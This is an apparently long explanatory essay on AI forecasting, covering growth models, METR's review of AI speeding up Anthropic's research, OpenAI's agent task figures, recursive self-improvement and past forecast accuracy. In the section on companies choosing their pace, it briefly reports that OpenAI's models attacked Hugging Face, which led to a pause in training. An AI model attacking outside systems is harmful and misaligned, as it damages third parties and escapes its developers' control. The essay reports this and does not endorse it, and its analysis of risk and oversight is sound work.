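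*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, which also published *AI 2027*, disputes both the slow adoption and the idea that AI progress has strict speed limits. One reason for doubt is that a sufficiently capable AI could redesign an office itself, which electric motors couldn't do for a factory. A firm doesn't need to rebuild anything to hire an accountant, and it might need to do very little to start using an AI that learns on the job as well as an accountant does. Current AI doesn't learn that well, so for now the comparison with electricity seems better.

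### The case for explosive growth

In an ordinary economy, companies can build more machines but can't build more workers. Each extra machine therefore adds less than the one before, because there are fewer people to run it. If machines could do everything workers do, this limit would disappear. Investment would produce both the tools and the workforce, and growth would depend on how quickly the machines paid for more machines:

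g = i × a − d

Here g is the growth rate, i is the share of output that goes into building more machines, a is the yearly output per dollar of machines, and d is the share of machines that wear out each year. Suppose AI hardware lasts about five years, so d is 0.2, and the economy reinvests 40% of its output. If a dollar of machines produces a dollar of output a year, the economy grows 20% a year. If it produces only 50 cents, the economy doesn't grow. Full automation can lead to extremely fast growth, but only if the machines are cheap enough relative to what they produce.

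If AI also does the research that improves the machines, a keeps rising and growth speeds up. Epoch AI's GATE model combines these steps into a simulation in which investment in computing power allows more automation, and the extra output pays for more computing power. Estimating how strong the research part of this loop is today requires evidence from inside the AI laboratories.

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the arguments for and against explosive growth. According to Karger and colleagues, they give it roughly even odds of happening by 2100 if someone develops AI that can broadly substitute for human labour. Regulation, physical limits and AI that doesn't do what people want could all prevent it. Because the estimate is conditional and extends to 2100, citing it as evidence for explosive growth by 2031 treats a long-range prediction as a short-range one.

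The two sides disagree less about economics than their conclusions suggest. In Jones and Tonetti's own model, growth becomes explosive once machines can do every task in producing goods and ideas, and they cite earlier work that reached the same result. The explosive case assumes that AI will cheaply take over practically all tasks, including physical ones, while the slow case assumes that some essential tasks will stay with people for a long time. Neither assumption follows from economic theory, so choosing between them requires evidence about robots, reliability and research.

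The time it takes to build memory factories and power lines makes slower effects more likely until 2031. If each round of investment takes two years to produce anything that can be reinvested, only two rounds can finish before the end of 2031. Software can improve faster, but an economy in which machines build more machines also needs factories, which take years to build.

### What both camps expect before 2029

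In July 2025, several people from the two camps spent two days at a workshop looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future, and were surprised to find none. In November they published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, in the magazine Asterisk. Nicholas Carlini, an AI researcher, drafted the statement, and the signatories included Narayanan and Kapoor from one camp and Kokotajlo and Lifland from the other.

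They agree that AI will be a normal technology until someone builds "strong AGI". By this they mean AI that can learn, adapt, work on its own and coordinate at least as well as the best people, and do virtually everything people do faster and more cheaply. Until then, a person whose task AI takes over can probably move to another task, and when AI automates part of a process, another part limits the whole. The *AI 2027* side accepted this last point, which is the bottleneck formula in words.

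They also agree that strong AGI within the next decade would not be normal at all, and Narayanan and Kapoor say it would mean their view had failed. They don't expect this, because they think strong AGI can't be developed in a laboratory and will need long interaction with the real world, which limits how fast it can arrive. The *AI 2027* side expects automated AI research to produce it sooner, and in November 2025 its three signatories gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035.

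Both sides expected the world in early 2029 to look basically like that of 2025, with people still doing most jobs. None of them would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. They also thought AI might match experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, possibly including ARC-AGI-3. GPT-6 Astra, using OpenAI's memory features, achieved a near-perfect score on that test earlier than they had suggested.

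One of their shared expectations already looks doubtful. They wrote that AI would not be able to discover new science independently in early 2029. AI has since produced new mathematics, so whether the prediction holds now depends on what counts as science and how much human help is allowed, which they didn't specify.

### What economists forecast

Karger and colleagues asked 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public about the American economy. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took about eight hours to complete.

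Each person gave probabilities for three levels of AI ability in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate one, it can do nearly all such jobs that take five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, and robots can work in any home or factory. On average, the economists gave the three scenarios probabilities of 39%, 47% and 14%. Everyone then forecast growth, first overall and then assuming the rapid scenario happens.

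| Group | Yearly growth, 2025–2029 | The same, if AI progress is rapid | Yearly growth, 2045–2049 | The same, if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The median economist expects growth only slightly above the 2.39% of 2021 to 2025, though higher than most official forecasts of around 2%. Even if AI progresses rapidly and beats people at most things, the median economist expects it to add less than a percentage point to growth by 2030, bringing growth back to roughly what it was in the 1990s. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, notes that the United States last had a decade of growth above 3.5% between 1992 and 2001.

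Economists mostly explained this by slow adoption, citing electricity, cars and personal computers. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips. The scenarios describe what AI could do, not how widely firms would use it, so excellent robots could exist in 2030 without many firms owning one. The bottleneck formula implies that AI would need to take over only about 7% of all work, at ten times human speed, for growth to be 3.3% rather than 2% for five years. Such a small share is believable for 2025 to 2029, since the best systems would arrive near the end of that period. It is harder to believe for the late 2040s, when firms would have had almost twenty years to adopt them.

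The median forecasts are also very uncertain. In the rapid scenario, the median economist gave an 80% chance that growth in the late 2040s would be between 1% and 7%. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree about long-run growth mainly because they disagree about how very capable AI would affect the economy, and less because of differences over how soon it will arrive. Better forecasts of AI ability alone would therefore leave most of this disagreement unresolved.

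The survey results call for some caution. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, and 147 finished the survey. The economists who finished were younger and more often European than those invited, though adjusting for experience and region changed the results little. They also all answered before the mid-2026 models came out.

### Figures for 2028 that would count against each model

The US Congressional Budget Office projects average TFP growth of 0.82% a year for 2025 to 2029. Adding Acemoglu's estimate gives about 0.9%, and adding Aghion and Bunel's central estimate gives 1.5%. The computer boom of the late 1990s added about 0.65 percentage points, so 1.5% would mean a boom of roughly that size. The thresholds below are illustrative.

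| Model | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Acemoglu's calculation | TFP growth averages more than 1.5% a year from 2026 to 2028 |
| Aghion and Bunel's central estimate | TFP growth averages less than 0.9% a year over the same period |
| *AI as Normal Technology*, and Jones and Tonetti's slower run | The American economy grows more than 5% in 2028, without a recession just before |
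| Explosive growth | AI that can do nearly all work more cheaply than people is on sale by the end of 2027, yet growth in 2028 stays below 3% |
| A loop in which AI pays for its own expansion, as in GATE | The largest technology companies spend less on data centres in 2028 than in 2026 |

The productivity tests are weak because recessions and later revisions can easily move TFP growth by half a point. No statistic could distinguish Acemoglu's estimate of 0.07 points from zero. A low figure would also be only weak evidence against Aghion and Bunel's estimate, which is an average over ten years, because the gains may come late. Building data centres raises GDP immediately, even if the AI they run turns out to be useless, so GDP growth of 3% in 2028 might reflect little more than construction.

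High investment would be poor evidence against the normal-technology view, since investors can be wrong about what a technology will earn. A fall in investment would be more informative, though a credit crunch could also cause one. Ordinary growth through 2028 wouldn't settle the dispute between Kokotajlo and Narayanan, because both expect it.

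## Whether AI is speeding up AI research

Kokotajlo and Narayanan disagree mainly about what will happen inside the AI laboratories. Kokotajlo expects AI to speed up work on its own successors (recursive self-improvement) so much that many long-range predictions become predictions for 2028 or 2030. That would require each round of improvement to take less time than the one before.

Until recently, the debate over whether AI speeds up AI research was mostly theoretical. In November 2026, METR published an assessment of how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic, and OpenAI released new figures from its own laboratory. AI clearly does a lot of useful research work at both companies, but it is much less clear how much faster their models are improving as a result.

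### How a fivefold gain becomes 11%

Faster coding, faster research and faster overall progress are easy to confuse, but a large gain in coding speed can have almost no effect on overall progress. If coding takes up 40% of a researcher's time and AI makes it five times as fast, the bottleneck formula from the last section shows that she does her whole job 1/(0.6 + 0.4/5), or about 1.47, times as fast.

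She also needs computers to run her experiments, and AI hasn't given her more of them. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) assumes that researchers' labour and computing power matter about equally. Under that assumption, progress in software, meaning better training methods and model designs, rises only with the square root of labour, so 1.47 times the labour produces 1.21 times the progress.

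Better software is in turn only one source of better models. The other is training them with more computing power. If each had contributed half of past progress, overall progress would now be 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.21, or about 1.11 times, as fast. The fivefold gain in coding has become 11%. In general,

overall speed-up = (1 − w) + w × √u

Here u is how many times faster researchers work, and w is the share of past progress that came from software. The table sets w at one half.

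| Researchers work faster by a factor of | Software improves faster by | Models improve faster by |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 3 | 2 |
| 12 | 3.5 | 2.2 |

Cotra also uses the formula in reverse to calculate that, if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers four to nine times faster. She then raises the estimate to perhaps ten, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner and the remaining ones take more work. She compares this to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less, because they would have to coordinate with each other.

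Code output alone can't show whether AI has sped up AI research. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa of METR thinks this plausibly means Anthropic's researchers get more than twice as much done, though some of his colleagues disagree. If coding had filled half the researchers' time and they couldn't speed up the other half, they could have used at most twice as much code. Either the other work got faster too, or much of the extra code is worth little.

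### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, Anthropic gave METR access to internal data that outsiders almost never see. METR's list of this data, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, includes test scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing power, staff surveys and about 15 interviews.

METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

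Some of the evidence comes from models that outsiders cannot test. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October. thezvi notes that adding the recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. From the public models alone, one could still argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued as before.

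METR is confident that training computing power didn't start growing faster, so computing power can't explain the acceleration. Its best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR thought a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it lasted. That argument is fairly weak by itself, because a rich company can keep hiring and buying data for a year. METR may have stronger reasons, but Anthropic redacted most of them.

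Staff using the best internal model said in informal polls and interviews that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. By the formula above, a true factor of 12 would make overall progress 2.2 times as fast, close to METR's estimate. But a true factor of four would make it only 1.5 times as fast, and staff surveys can easily be off by a factor of three. In May METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic for relying on such a survey, citing its small sample and the framing of its questions. Programmers in METR's first trial also misjudged their own productivity, failing to notice that AI had slowed them down.

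So far, AI mostly assists with AI research. METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, but METR saw signs that AI working alone would soon matter more. It found no shortage of data, computing power or ideas that would clearly stop the acceleration within 12 months. METR isn't confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more.

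#### What Anthropic removed, and why

METR gave Anthropic a full version of about 100 pages. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers have to trust METR's judgement more than METR would like. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics also doubt whether METR can act as a check on Anthropic while it depends on the company for access. METR doesn't accept payment for its assessments, but companies give it free use of their models.

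Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, responded that many of METR's conclusions match his own. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes his statement in full. He wrote that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, but "it's hard to say exactly how much". He admitted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR worries about.

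METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report, and KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that the public one "overall understates" the acceleration. This is evidence against the suspicion that Anthropic was exaggerating its progress to appeal to investors when it was about to sell shares to the public.

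Anthropic's safety policy requires extra precautions once AI progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the change is plausibly due to AI. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't involved in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already met it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

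### Half the tasks at OpenAI

The figures OpenAI published on 18 November cover work its researchers hand to coding agents, so they are closer to everyday research than any benchmark. Between March and October, the agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

The kind of task makes a large difference. The first, second, fifth and last rows come from OpenAI's own breakdown, as reported by *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The other rows are broader categories of work listed in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

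| Work | Share that agents complete alone |
|---|---|
| Monitoring a training run | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Analysis in general | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure in general | 43% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

An agent that monitors a training run overnight saves someone a night shift but doesn't make the run any shorter. The researchers also still supply nearly all the main ideas. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), they credited people with every core idea behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released the same day as the figures, some who worked on the first stage of training developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said their main idea began to work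 only after Codex suggested a change.

OpenAI's researchers value the agents. In October, the median researcher's daily use would have cost a customer $2,400, up from $1,500 in September. In a survey of 101 staff, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of the team's people, or 30% of its computing power, to keep the best agents for three months, though the question was hypothetical.

The rise in success rates may also misstate how much the agents improved, because researchers choose what to delegate. The rise will understate the improvement if researchers hand over harder work as the agents get better, and overstate it if they learn to avoid the jobs that agents do badly. To separate improvement from changes in delegation, OpenAI would have to run old and new models on the same set of past tasks.

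### Two hours or sixteen minutes

OpenAI's October figures imply that its agents can do tasks of about two hours or about 15 minutes, depending on the success rate required.

The midpoint length is about 2.8 hours for the shorter tasks and 5.7 hours for the longer ones, using geometric means. The odds of success are 46 to 54 (0.85) on the shorter tasks and 35 to 65 (0.54) on the longer ones, so halving the length of a task multiplies the odds by about 1.6. The calculation assumes that this pattern continues for even shorter tasks, as it does on the S-shaped curve METR uses for time horizons.

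A 50% success rate means odds of 1, only slightly above 0.85, so reaching it takes a third of a halving and gives a length of about 2.2 hours. An 80% success rate means odds of 4, which takes almost three and a half halvings and reduces the length to about 16 minutes. The same calculation for March gives the other column below.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
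| Success on tasks of four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |
| Task length at 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Task length at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The length of task that agents complete with 50% success grew about 2.6-fold in seven months, while the length at 80% success hardly grew. The agents improved most on long tasks that they used to fail almost every time, which flattens the curve of success rate against task length. Whether progress looks rapid or almost absent therefore depends on which row a reader picks, even though both rows come from the same four percentages.

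The 80% row is much less certain, because it extends the curve far below the shortest tasks used in the calculation. The 80% length would be 20 minutes if the October figure for longer tasks were 34% instead of 35%, and 13 minutes if it were 36%, but the 50% length would barely change. If one task in ten was so badly specified that nobody could have done it, the agents' 80% length on the rest would be about 26 minutes.

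In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam also gets 16 minutes, but he uses more detailed data and adjusts for ambiguous tasks and broken tools, so the exact match is partly luck. He estimates nine minutes for Google, from a chart that covers only one period. That is one forty-first of what benchmark trends would suggest, compared with one thirty-third at OpenAI. He thinks forecasters should now rely on real work, where agents are improving far more slowly than *AI 2027* or METR's trend would predict.

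Naam is right that a laboratory can't predict from a benchmark score how much of its own work AI will do. But part of the gap between METR's and OpenAI's estimates comes from how each counts human time. METR times skilled outsiders, and Naam notes that an expert in the particular field could be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates are based on its own experts' time, adjusting for a tenfold difference would leave a real gap of only three or four times, or about two doublings.

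An 80% standard may also be too strict for research. A researcher who can quickly tell a good result from a bad one can let an agent try several times. If each attempt had an independent 46% chance of success, at least one of three would succeed 84% of the time. But a model often fails the same task every time, so repeated attempts help less than this calculation suggests. Agents also produce work that looks finished but contains serious mistakes, and checking it can take longer than running the agent again.

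Naam's figures are good evidence that agents can't run research projects alone in late 2026, but weaker evidence about how much agents speed up the people who supervise them.

### The forecast of a superhuman researcher in 2027

Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote *AI 2027*, made a much bolder forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All of them now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather keep its AI researchers and fire all its people than keep the world's best human researchers and have no AI. Their individual estimates of the chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028 range from 35% to 65%.

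One analysis starts from METR's estimate that the pace of progress has doubled and that AI causes about 80% of the acceleration, and concludes that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast as before. Simple arithmetic gives nearly the same number. If models improve 1.9 times as fast, the increase is 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72, so AI alone would make progress 1.72 times as fast.

This puts the real world five months ahead of the story in *AI 2027*, which surprised its authors. Less than three months earlier, even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one, the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November was less than 4%. They then used several methods to estimate when the superhuman researcher would arrive.

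| Method | Arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in "research taste", the ability to judge which ideas are worth trying | July to September 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up gained from each extra point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
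| Run their full model, keeping only the versions that give 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The dates agree fairly well, but the methods are far from independent because most of them use Anthropic's data, either directly or through METR. If Anthropic's index or its staff's estimates are misleading, most of the dates will be wrong in the same direction. The full model also gives later dates if it includes an estimate that the speed-up was only 1.2 in May.

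The starting value is uncertain. If overall progress is only 1.3 times as fast and AI causes half of the increase, AI's contribution is a factor of 1.15. If progress is three times as fast and AI causes 80% of the increase, AI's contribution is a factor of 2.6. METR would not be surprised by an overall figure of 1.3 or three, but a contribution of 1.15 also requires METR's 80% estimate to be too high.

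Extrapolating from the tasks already automated has a different weakness, which is that AI probably takes over the easiest tasks first. Choosing what to work on may be among the last. OpenAI's staff still think that people do this better than AI, although one of them had no confidence that this would stay true for long. The remaining human work could delay the rest of the research for years, or a single better model could take over most of that work.

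People who broadly accept METR's findings still disagree with the predicted dates. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi, who expects very rapid progress, puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 not far below 50%. The 35–65% forecast about white-collar work, which concerns AI's capability rather than its adoption, is bolder because it requires AI to master nearly every other profession by the same deadline.

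### Did spending or catching up do it?

A large part of the argument for 2027 depends on AI having caused the acceleration at Anthropic. Two other explanations deserve serious attention.

The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose work Naam describes, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to account for much of the acceleration. Their analysis doesn't show how much came from AI. METR's finding covers only part of this question because it concerns computing power for training, and a company can also spend more on experiments, staff and data.

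The effects of AI and of spending are hard to separate, because AI is now one of the laboratories' largest expenses. At $2,400 a day, the median OpenAI researcher would use about $600,000 worth of agents in a working year of 250 days. An economist might count that as a larger input, while METR would count the results as a speed-up due to AI. Both could be right, but the distinction matters for forecasting because a speed-up that depends on spending can't continue after the money runs out.

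The second explanation is that Anthropic was catching up with its rivals. A company that starts behind can copy methods that others have already shown to work. Suppose it used to gain 8 points a year while the leaders gained 14, and now gains 15. It is improving about 1.9 times as fast as before, but hardly faster than the leaders. METR lists Anthropic's unusually slow early growth as one reason its estimate could be too high, and Naam attributes much of Anthropic's public acceleration to catching up.

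OpenAI's figures fit this explanation. By its internal version of the index, its best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, while Epoch AI measures 14 points a year for the leading models since late 2024. That is 17% faster. If AI had doubled the pace everywhere, OpenAI's rate should be closer to 28 points a year. The comparison isn't perfect, because the two periods overlap and OpenAI may have used some of the gain to make its models cheaper. Still, OpenAI's researchers have excellent agents and use them heavily, so this is probably the best public evidence against a general doubling.

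If Anthropic's models keep improving at the same rate through 2027, catching up with other developers will become a much less plausible explanation for their fast progress, because it can't explain progress made after Anthropic has caught up.

On the evidence so far, AI is probably speeding up progress at Anthropic meaningfully, and a speedup of 1.7 times is possible. A speedup of 1.2 to 1.5 times would fit OpenAI's data better.

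### How strong the loop has to be

Even if AI has doubled the pace of progress, the doubling could be a one-off. An intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster until it far exceeds people, requires each improvement to make the next one come sooner. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides this feedback loop into three stages: better AI does more research work, more research work with the same number of computers increases overall research effort, and more effort produces better AI.

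We can give each stage a number. Let a be how many times research labour doubles when AI ability doubles, and let b be how many times total effort doubles when labour does. Finally, c is how many times ability doubles when the total effort so far doubles. Their product is the strength of the loop:

r = a × b × c

If r is above 1, each doubling of ability takes less time than the last. If r is below 1, each takes longer, unless the company adds more computers or people. Each doubling takes 2^((1−r)/c) times as long as the one before.

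Suppose a is 2, c is 0.8, and the first doubling takes six months. If b is 0.5, the square-root rule that Cotra uses, then r is 0.8 and each doubling takes 19% longer than the one before. Ten doublings take about 12 years. If b is 0.75, r is 1.2, each doubling takes 16% less time than the one before, and ten doublings take about two years and seven months. All these numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a slight disagreement about how much a shortage of computers holds researchers back can lead well-informed people looking at the same laboratory to predict the same event for 2029 or for 2039.

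Economists at METR are working on the same question. In July 2026, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discussed a new paper in METR's *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which models whether the feedback could be strong enough to sustain the acceleration.

Davidson thinks METR's findings are strong evidence about the first stage. A moderate improvement in AI ability produced a large increase in research labour, so a is higher than he had thought. He changed his mind much less about the second stage. The doubling shows that a shortage of computers doesn't prevent all acceleration from the start, but the shortage could still become serious later. Some of the best methods may also work only in models larger than any yet trained, and a company can't discover those methods by thinking harder about small models.

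He therefore became much more confident that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that an explosion would follow. This seems right. The current acceleration is compatible with r below 1, because the companies are also adding computers and money every month, so one year of fast progress doesn't show that the loop can run by itself.

### A pace that companies can choose

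The AI Futures forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows down by much, which was not entirely true in 2026. After its models attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning while it improved security, testing and monitoring, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). Axios reported in August that the pause lasted two weeks.

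The two-week pause shows that a company can stop part of its most valuable work when it is worried enough. Two weeks barely changes a five-year forecast, but a six-month pause would move the expected arrival of a superhuman AI researcher from late 2027 to mid-2028. OpenAI has also put more people onto safety. The time its researchers recorded on safety work rose 77% between January and September, and some of that time would otherwise have gone into making models more capable.

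In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the AI industry to slow down. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed. METR estimated that Anthropic was meanwhile improving its own models at about twice the old rate. A company that slows down alone may lose its lead, so public support for slowing down is weak evidence that any company will do it.

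Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If the pause happens, no superhuman AI researcher will arrive in 2027, but that won't show whether their estimate of the technology was right. Anyone scoring their forecast should therefore first check whether the laboratories slowed down.

### Measurements to watch in 2027

Outsiders should learn more soon. McCandlish has promised Anthropic's own analysis of how fast it is progressing. Since October, six METR employees have also had access to Anthropic's systems similar to what its own risk staff have. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that they can publish without prior approval, apart from limited redactions. But the redactions can cover details of how the models are built, which outsiders may need to judge what caused a speed-up.

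The thresholds below are illustrative, and they assume that no laboratory pauses for long.

| Measurement at the end of 2027 | Result that would suggest a strong loop | Result that would suggest a weak one |
|---|---|---|
| How fast Anthropic's models improve, compared with the rate before October 2025 | More than 3 times as fast, and still rising | Less than 1.5 times as fast |
| Points a year that OpenAI's models gain on its internal index | More than 25 | 14 to 17 |
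| Length of OpenAI's research tasks that agents complete 80% of the time, on a fixed set of tasks | More than four hours | Less than one hour |
| Who supplied the core ideas behind the latest models, according to the researchers | Mostly AI | Still almost entirely people |

The first measurement would be the most informative, because a strong feedback loop implies that progress keeps accelerating. If Anthropic continues at twice the old rate, the result will be ambiguous. Cotra points out that keeping up the faster pace requires AI to help more and more as the easy ideas run out. So a steady rate could mean that AI is quickly getting better at research while research gets harder just as quickly.

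None of these measurements would prove what caused a change. A randomized trial could test this more directly. A laboratory could divide its research teams at random, keep the newest model from half of them for two months, and have experts judge the results without knowing which teams had it. The teams would have to work on separate problems so that those without the model couldn't use discoveries the others made with it. The median OpenAI researcher said that keeping the agents was worth 40% of the team's staff, so a company that believed this figure would expect to lose a great deal of research by running the trial.

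## What forecasters got right and wrong, and what they expect by 2031

Many AI forecasts made since 2022 can now be checked, though it is too early to know whether a superhuman AI researcher will arrive in 2027. These forecasts are a better test of forecasting than Simon's or Kurzweil's predictions because most included probabilities and the forecasters knew beforehand how they would be scored.

### The tournament of 2022

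In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 superforecasters and subject specialists answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics between June and October 2022, and tried to change each other's minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* scores their forecasts on the 38 questions, out of 172, that had an answer by mid-2025.

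The table shows the probability each group gave to results that AI later achieved. MATH tests competition mathematics, MMLU tests general knowledge, and QuALITY tests understanding of long texts.

| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Specialists' probability |
|---|---|---|
| The best score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The best score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| The best score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
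| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The specialists did better here, but this may be because specialists tend to be optimistic about their own subject. They were further off than the superforecasters on climate technology, where both groups expected too much progress. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median forecast was 0.32 million among superforecasters and 0.60 million among specialists.

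Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But the typical individual forecaster couldn't beat two simple rules, which assumed either that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. The median of everyone's answers was much more accurate, but it still didn't beat the trend rule. The rules had an advantage because many of the questions concerned rare events or things that change slowly. Even so, a forecaster should start from the trend and depart from it only for a good reason.

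### A panel overtaken by events

LEAP, the panel that forecast the share of driverless taxi rides, began in June 2025. Murphy and colleagues recruited 339 experts, including highly cited AI scientists, economists, staff of the leading AI companies and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same monthly surveys. For most quantities, panellists give a median and the values they think the outcome has a 25% and a 75% chance of falling below. They also explain their reasoning. A typical expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys.

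Several of their forecasts went out of date within months. The outcomes below come mostly from Todd, who sits on the panel himself.

| Quantity | What panellists expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, tiers 1–3 | 75% in 2030 (median expert) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 14% in 2026 and 33% in 2030 (median expert) | At least 33% around the end of 2025 |
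| 80% time horizon | 3 hours at the end of 2026 (most panellists) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work assisted by AI | 4% at the end of 2025 (most panellists) | 5.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic together | $90 billion at the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The programming forecast failed fastest. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached the score expected for 2030 almost immediately after the survey closed on 20 December 2025. But the test is small. A reader of the Institute's post noted that GPT-5.2 had solved five of 15 problems, while each of the best earlier models had solved one. Luck on a few problems could therefore explain part of the jump, but not why the panel expected that score to take five years.

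Epoch AI's repairs to FrontierMath in June 2026 make the latest score look a little better, but the best score had already reached 40% by the end of 2025.

### Forecasters who scored themselves

In January 2026, the best model had a 50% time horizon of about five hours. Ajeya Cotra predicted that month that the best time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40. Seven weeks later, after Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast had been much too conservative, and she raised her guess to more than 100 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 tasks in METR's collection that take people over eight hours at least once each.

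The latest figure, about a working week for GPT-6 Astra, lies between Cotra's two forecasts, although METR has changed its tasks since she made them. Her first forecast was too low, but she may have raised it too much. Her forecasts for 2025, made a year earlier, were too high on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath and much too low on revenue. She expected the leading companies' combined annualized revenue to reach $17 billion, and it reached about $30 billion.

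In March 2025, Todd argued in an article that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, and many readers accused him of believing company hype. When he later reviewed the article, he found that about three of its forecasts for the end of 2026 were on track and three or four were too slow. Of the outcomes he later forecast for LEAP, three fell within the range he had given and two came much sooner than he expected.

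He blames most of the errors on often choosing a value halfway between AI's old trend and the faster one that began in 2024. In early 2025, nobody knew whether the faster pace would last. He also misread low benchmark scores because he didn't realise that a rise from 2% to 4% can take as much improvement as one from 10% to 20%.

The group behind *AI 2027* has also graded its own story. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimated in August that events were moving 70–90% as fast as in the story. At that pace, something the story puts two years after publication would take between 2.2 and 2.9 years. Revenue was ahead of the story, which gave the largest AI company $38 billion a year in September 2026. According to Todd, Anthropic was earning at a rate of about $65 billion a year.

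This is an impressive result for a forecast that many people dismissed as fiction, but it covers the least controversial part of the story. A good grade for 2025 and 2026 shows that the team understood the trends of those years, but not whether the feedback loop that drives the rest of the story is as strong as they think.

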